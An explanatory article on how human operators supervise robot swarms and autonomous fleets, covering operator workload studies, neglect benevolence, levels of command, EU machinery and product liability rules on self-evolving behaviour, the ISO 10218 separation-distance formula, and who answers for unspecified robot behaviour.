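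When the programme's most important visitors came, the commander had 91 physical robots in the launch area and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated robots, the number used rose to 103. Two days later, the team placed 140 physical robots in the launch area and deployed 110 vehicles, but two commanders shared the work. In the shifts that Adams and colleagues describe in detail, totals above 100 therefore involved either simulated robots or a second commander. Their evidence supports a somewhat lower number for one commander using only physical robots, though still far more than anyone could steer by hand.

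Every five seconds, a program estimated the commander's workload from 0 to 100, using measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377 (about 3%) were in overload. In front of the visitors, the share was 16%. Eight of the twelve shifts included some overload.

The longest spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came when almost nothing was flying. The radio network had failed repeatedly, and the commander was trying to issue tactics through a system that kept needing a restart. Technical faults seem to have strained the commanders at least as much as the number of robots did. One commander said "We were flying blind" about continuing to issue orders in another shift, when position data arrived at least half a minute late.

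The 3% figure is uncertain. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system since 2017. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft, although watching the swarm was probably much of the job. On the other hand, stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which made the program overestimate their physical workload.

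The "one person" figure also leaves out the people who supported the commander. They acted as safety spotters, changed batteries after every 10 to 20 minutes of flight, ran the program that assigned the robots, and walked through the launch area reactivating drones that had been ruled out of action in the exercise. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five human roles in another OFFSET team: a commander, an operator who turned the plan into tactics, an engineer who monitored the network and the robots' health, a field operations officer, and field support staff. A company that budgets for one employee per hundred robots based on these trials will be understaffed.

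### When it helps to wait

In the fan-out formula, the time a robot spends unattended is a drawback that the operator must limit. But a group of robots can perform better if the operator waits between commands, because the group needs time to settle after one command before it can respond well to the next. Researchers call this neglect benevolence.

Suppose an operator tells a swarm to head north. Each robot's compass is slightly off, so their headings are at first spread over about 40°. Every two seconds, each robot turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, which halves the spread. After six seconds, the spread is down to 5°. If the operator gives a new heading every two seconds, and each one resets the spread to 40°, the spread never falls below 20° and the swarm drifts apart.

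Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) ran a very similar test in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. Twenty-one people each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100 m by 100 m field to find hidden targets. A target counted as found only if six robots detected it together. In one condition, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and the picture on the screen was 10 seconds old. In another, the delays were the same, but the screen also showed where each robot was likely to be.

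| Condition | Commands given | Connectedness of swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The connectedness measure is zero if the swarm has split up. With the delay, people waited to see what each command did before giving another, and their swarms held together better. But people still found fewer targets, so a slow radio link doesn't help overall. The prediction recovered most of the loss, while people still gave fewer commands. Walker and colleagues reasonably interpret this as support for neglect benevolence, though a cleaner test would have asked some people to wait when there was no delay.

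Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) later proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* that the effect exists for a class of linear systems, and gave an algorithm for finding the best moment to act. People are poor at judging that moment unaided, but Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* that they learned to approximate it, and that a display of how close the swarm was to agreement could help them.

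When dozens of robots took off together at Fort Campbell, many blocked each other. The commanders already had a similar habit of leaving the robots to sort this out. On the visitors' day, the commander instead intervened early to get the swarm moving, and overload followed within minutes.

No proof gives the settling time of a learned team, but engineers can measure it by repeating the same pair of commands with different gaps between them. An emergency stop has to work at once, without waiting for the team to settle, even if it leaves the group in disorder.

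### Robots, groups and objectives

An operator can command one robot, command a group, or change the objective that all the robots' behaviour comes from. Each type of intervention corrects different mistakes.

| Command to | Example | What a person can correct | What it doesn't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | Back out of the doorway | A fault or misjudgement in that robot | The same misjudgement in the others |
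| A group | Survey the north building; everyone pull over | Where the robots go, how many, and when | How each robot acts on the way |
| The objective | Penalise side-road cars for going first | A habit the whole fleet shares | Anything that must change today |

Commanding robots individually gives the most precise control, but it is the first method to become unmanageable as the number of robots grows. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, argues that one person can't choose a route, resolve a collision, assign a goal and restore a lost radio link for every aircraft in a team before the situation changes again. Adams and colleagues observed commanders who could not trust the program to choose robots and had to pick them one by one. One commander had to send out only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a wrong choice could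 launch a real drone near the safety crew. The commanders found this work tedious and error-prone, and it left them no attention for the mission.

Commanding a group takes about the same effort for ten robots as for a hundred, but an operator can't use group commands to find out why one robot keeps failing. In the other OFFSET team, the operator turned to the health engineer for that. This arrangement keeps individual control available without giving it to the busiest person.

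Taking a few robots away from an overloaded operator may not make the work feel easier. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports two studies, with 34 participants in all, in which people monitored simulated drone swarms whose size changed between episodes. After a small decrease, their perceived workload stayed high, while larger changes seemed to reset it. Performance barely changed when the swarm grew or shrank slightly, so the finding is more about perceived workload than errors, but it suggests handing over a large share of the robots or none.

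Changing the objective affects every robot and is the only one of the three that removes a shared habit. In the Tartu driving study, cars on the main road gave way to cars from side roads. A remote operator could hold back one side-road car, or slow all the cars in a district, but the cars would still behave the same way at the next junction. Only a change to the reward, the training data or the rules in the software would fix this. Reward conditioning lets engineers quickly adjust terms already in the reward, but otherwise they have to retrain the policy and repeat the tests.

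Waymo acted at all three levels within a few days. During the power cut, its human agents answered requests from individual cars and its managers ordered the fleet to park. By the following Tuesday, the company was rolling out a change to how every car handles a power cut. The queue of requests formed because agents had to answer the same question separately for each car, when one answer would have worked for all of them.

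### "Self-evolving behaviour" in European law

Laws must also cover robots whose behaviour nobody fully specified. The main EU law for factory and warehouse robots is Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 (corrected from 14 January in the original text). Robotaxis on public roads come under separate vehicle rules.

The regulation refers to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. It doesn't forbid such behaviour. Before selling the machine, the manufacturer has to assess the risks, including hazards it can foresee from the *intended evolution* of the behaviour over the machine's life.

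If a warehouse cart is designed to learn shorter routes as it works, the manufacturer intends the routes to change and does not have to list each one. But it can foresee that many carts may come to favour the same doorway, so it must assess the danger to people who walk through it. If the carts also start pushing pallets aside to clear a path, which nobody intended, the phrase about intended evolution may not cover that behaviour. Other requirements still apply. The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. If software performs a safety function, the system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

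Much then depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. "Carry loads between marked bays" rules out pushing pallets, but "move goods around the warehouse" arguably allows it. Makers of general-purpose robots have a commercial reason to choose the broader wording, which inspectors have good reason to question.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that go on learning after sale. A policy that engineers train in simulation and then freeze would fall outside, even if it does things they never programmed, such as the racing drones' blocking. On this reading, emergent behaviour is a different category from self-evolving behaviour, because a frozen policy can still surprise its owner in a new building. On a broader reading, any logic produced by machine learning counts. The general duty to assess a machine's risks applies either way, but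 a manufacturer would want to know whether the additional requirements also apply.

The strictest procedure, assessment by an independent body, applies to safety components, and to systems built into machinery, that both have self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning and perform a safety function. A learned gait doesn't trigger this requirement merely by being learned, but a learned detector that stops the robot when a person comes near may well do so. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to leave stopping to a separate filter that doesn't learn.

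The regulation also requires that the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine get a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and an alert when an unforeseen or dangerous situation needs intervention. The supervisor may only start or stop the machine remotely or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when this supervisory function is inactive. The regulation does not limit how many machines one person may supervise, although it is hard to see how one person could get a complete and accurate view of forty robots that all need attention.

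Stopping when the link fails makes sense in a warehouse, where a stationary cart is mostly a nuisance. On a city street, the same rule would leave hundreds of cars stopped in the road whenever the phone network went down.

### Safety functions for any controller

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition has two parts. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that build them into a working installation. The standard sets out safety functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or position, and how reliable each must be. It also incorporates guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace and covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

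One of the methods for shared workspaces keeps a minimum distance between person and robot. In simplified form,

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s,$$

where $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $t_r$ is the robot's reaction time, $t_s$ is its stopping time and $d_s$ is how far it travels while stopping. With a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot arm moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 s, a stopping time of 0.4 s and a stopping distance of 0.2 m, the minimum is $0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1$ m, plus an allowance for sensor errors.

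This calculation is the same whether a programmer or a training algorithm produced the arm's movement, so the standard can be used for learned robots without special rules, provided that the safety functions don't rely on the learned policy. But these functions only limit speed, force and distance. They don't stop a robot from sorting blocks that it should have left alone, or twelve robots from filling a corridor that somebody needs. They also suit arms on fixed bases better than humanoids, since a walking robot may fall over when its motors stop.

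### Who answers for behaviour nobody specified?

European law makes the manufacturer primarily responsible, but a buyer who changes the machine can take on some of that responsibility. Under the machinery regulation, anyone who makes a substantial modification assumes the manufacturer's duties for what the change affects. A software change counts as substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. So a factory that fine-tunes a robot foundation model within the supplier's limits probably remains a user, but one that trains its robot to handle knives when the supplier had planned for boxes may legally become the manufacturer.

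A separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), governs compensation for injuries caused by products sold from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Its introductory recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. So a company can't avoid liability by showing that no engineer wrote the behaviour.

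It seems right to start by holding the manufacturer responsible, because it chose the objective, the training conditions and the tests, and had the best chance of finding the behaviour before anyone got hurt. The counter-argument is that a manufacturer can't test for every building and every crowd, and that the owner decides where the robots work, how many there are and who watches them. Koopman's diagnosis of the San Francisco jam concerned these operating choices. When one company both builds and runs the fleet, as Waymo does, it is at least responsible for both sets of choices.

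The remote operator is the easiest person to blame but often has the least control. In the example above, an operator who handles a request every 30 seconds gets through 960 in an eight-hour shift. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on human-swarm teams in emergencies, argues that whether a person in the loop has meaningful control depends on what the operators can see, how the system shows them its uncertainty, whether they can contest and override it, and how their organisation judges their decisions afterwards.

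The pressure on operators will probably grow. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that Adams expects large-scale drone delivery to require one person to be responsible for many aircraft. A company should not make someone bear the blame for the aircraft just by giving them the job of watching them. If an investigation finds that an operator had half a minute, an outdated map and 39 other robots waiting, the person who set the staffing level has more to explain than the operator does.
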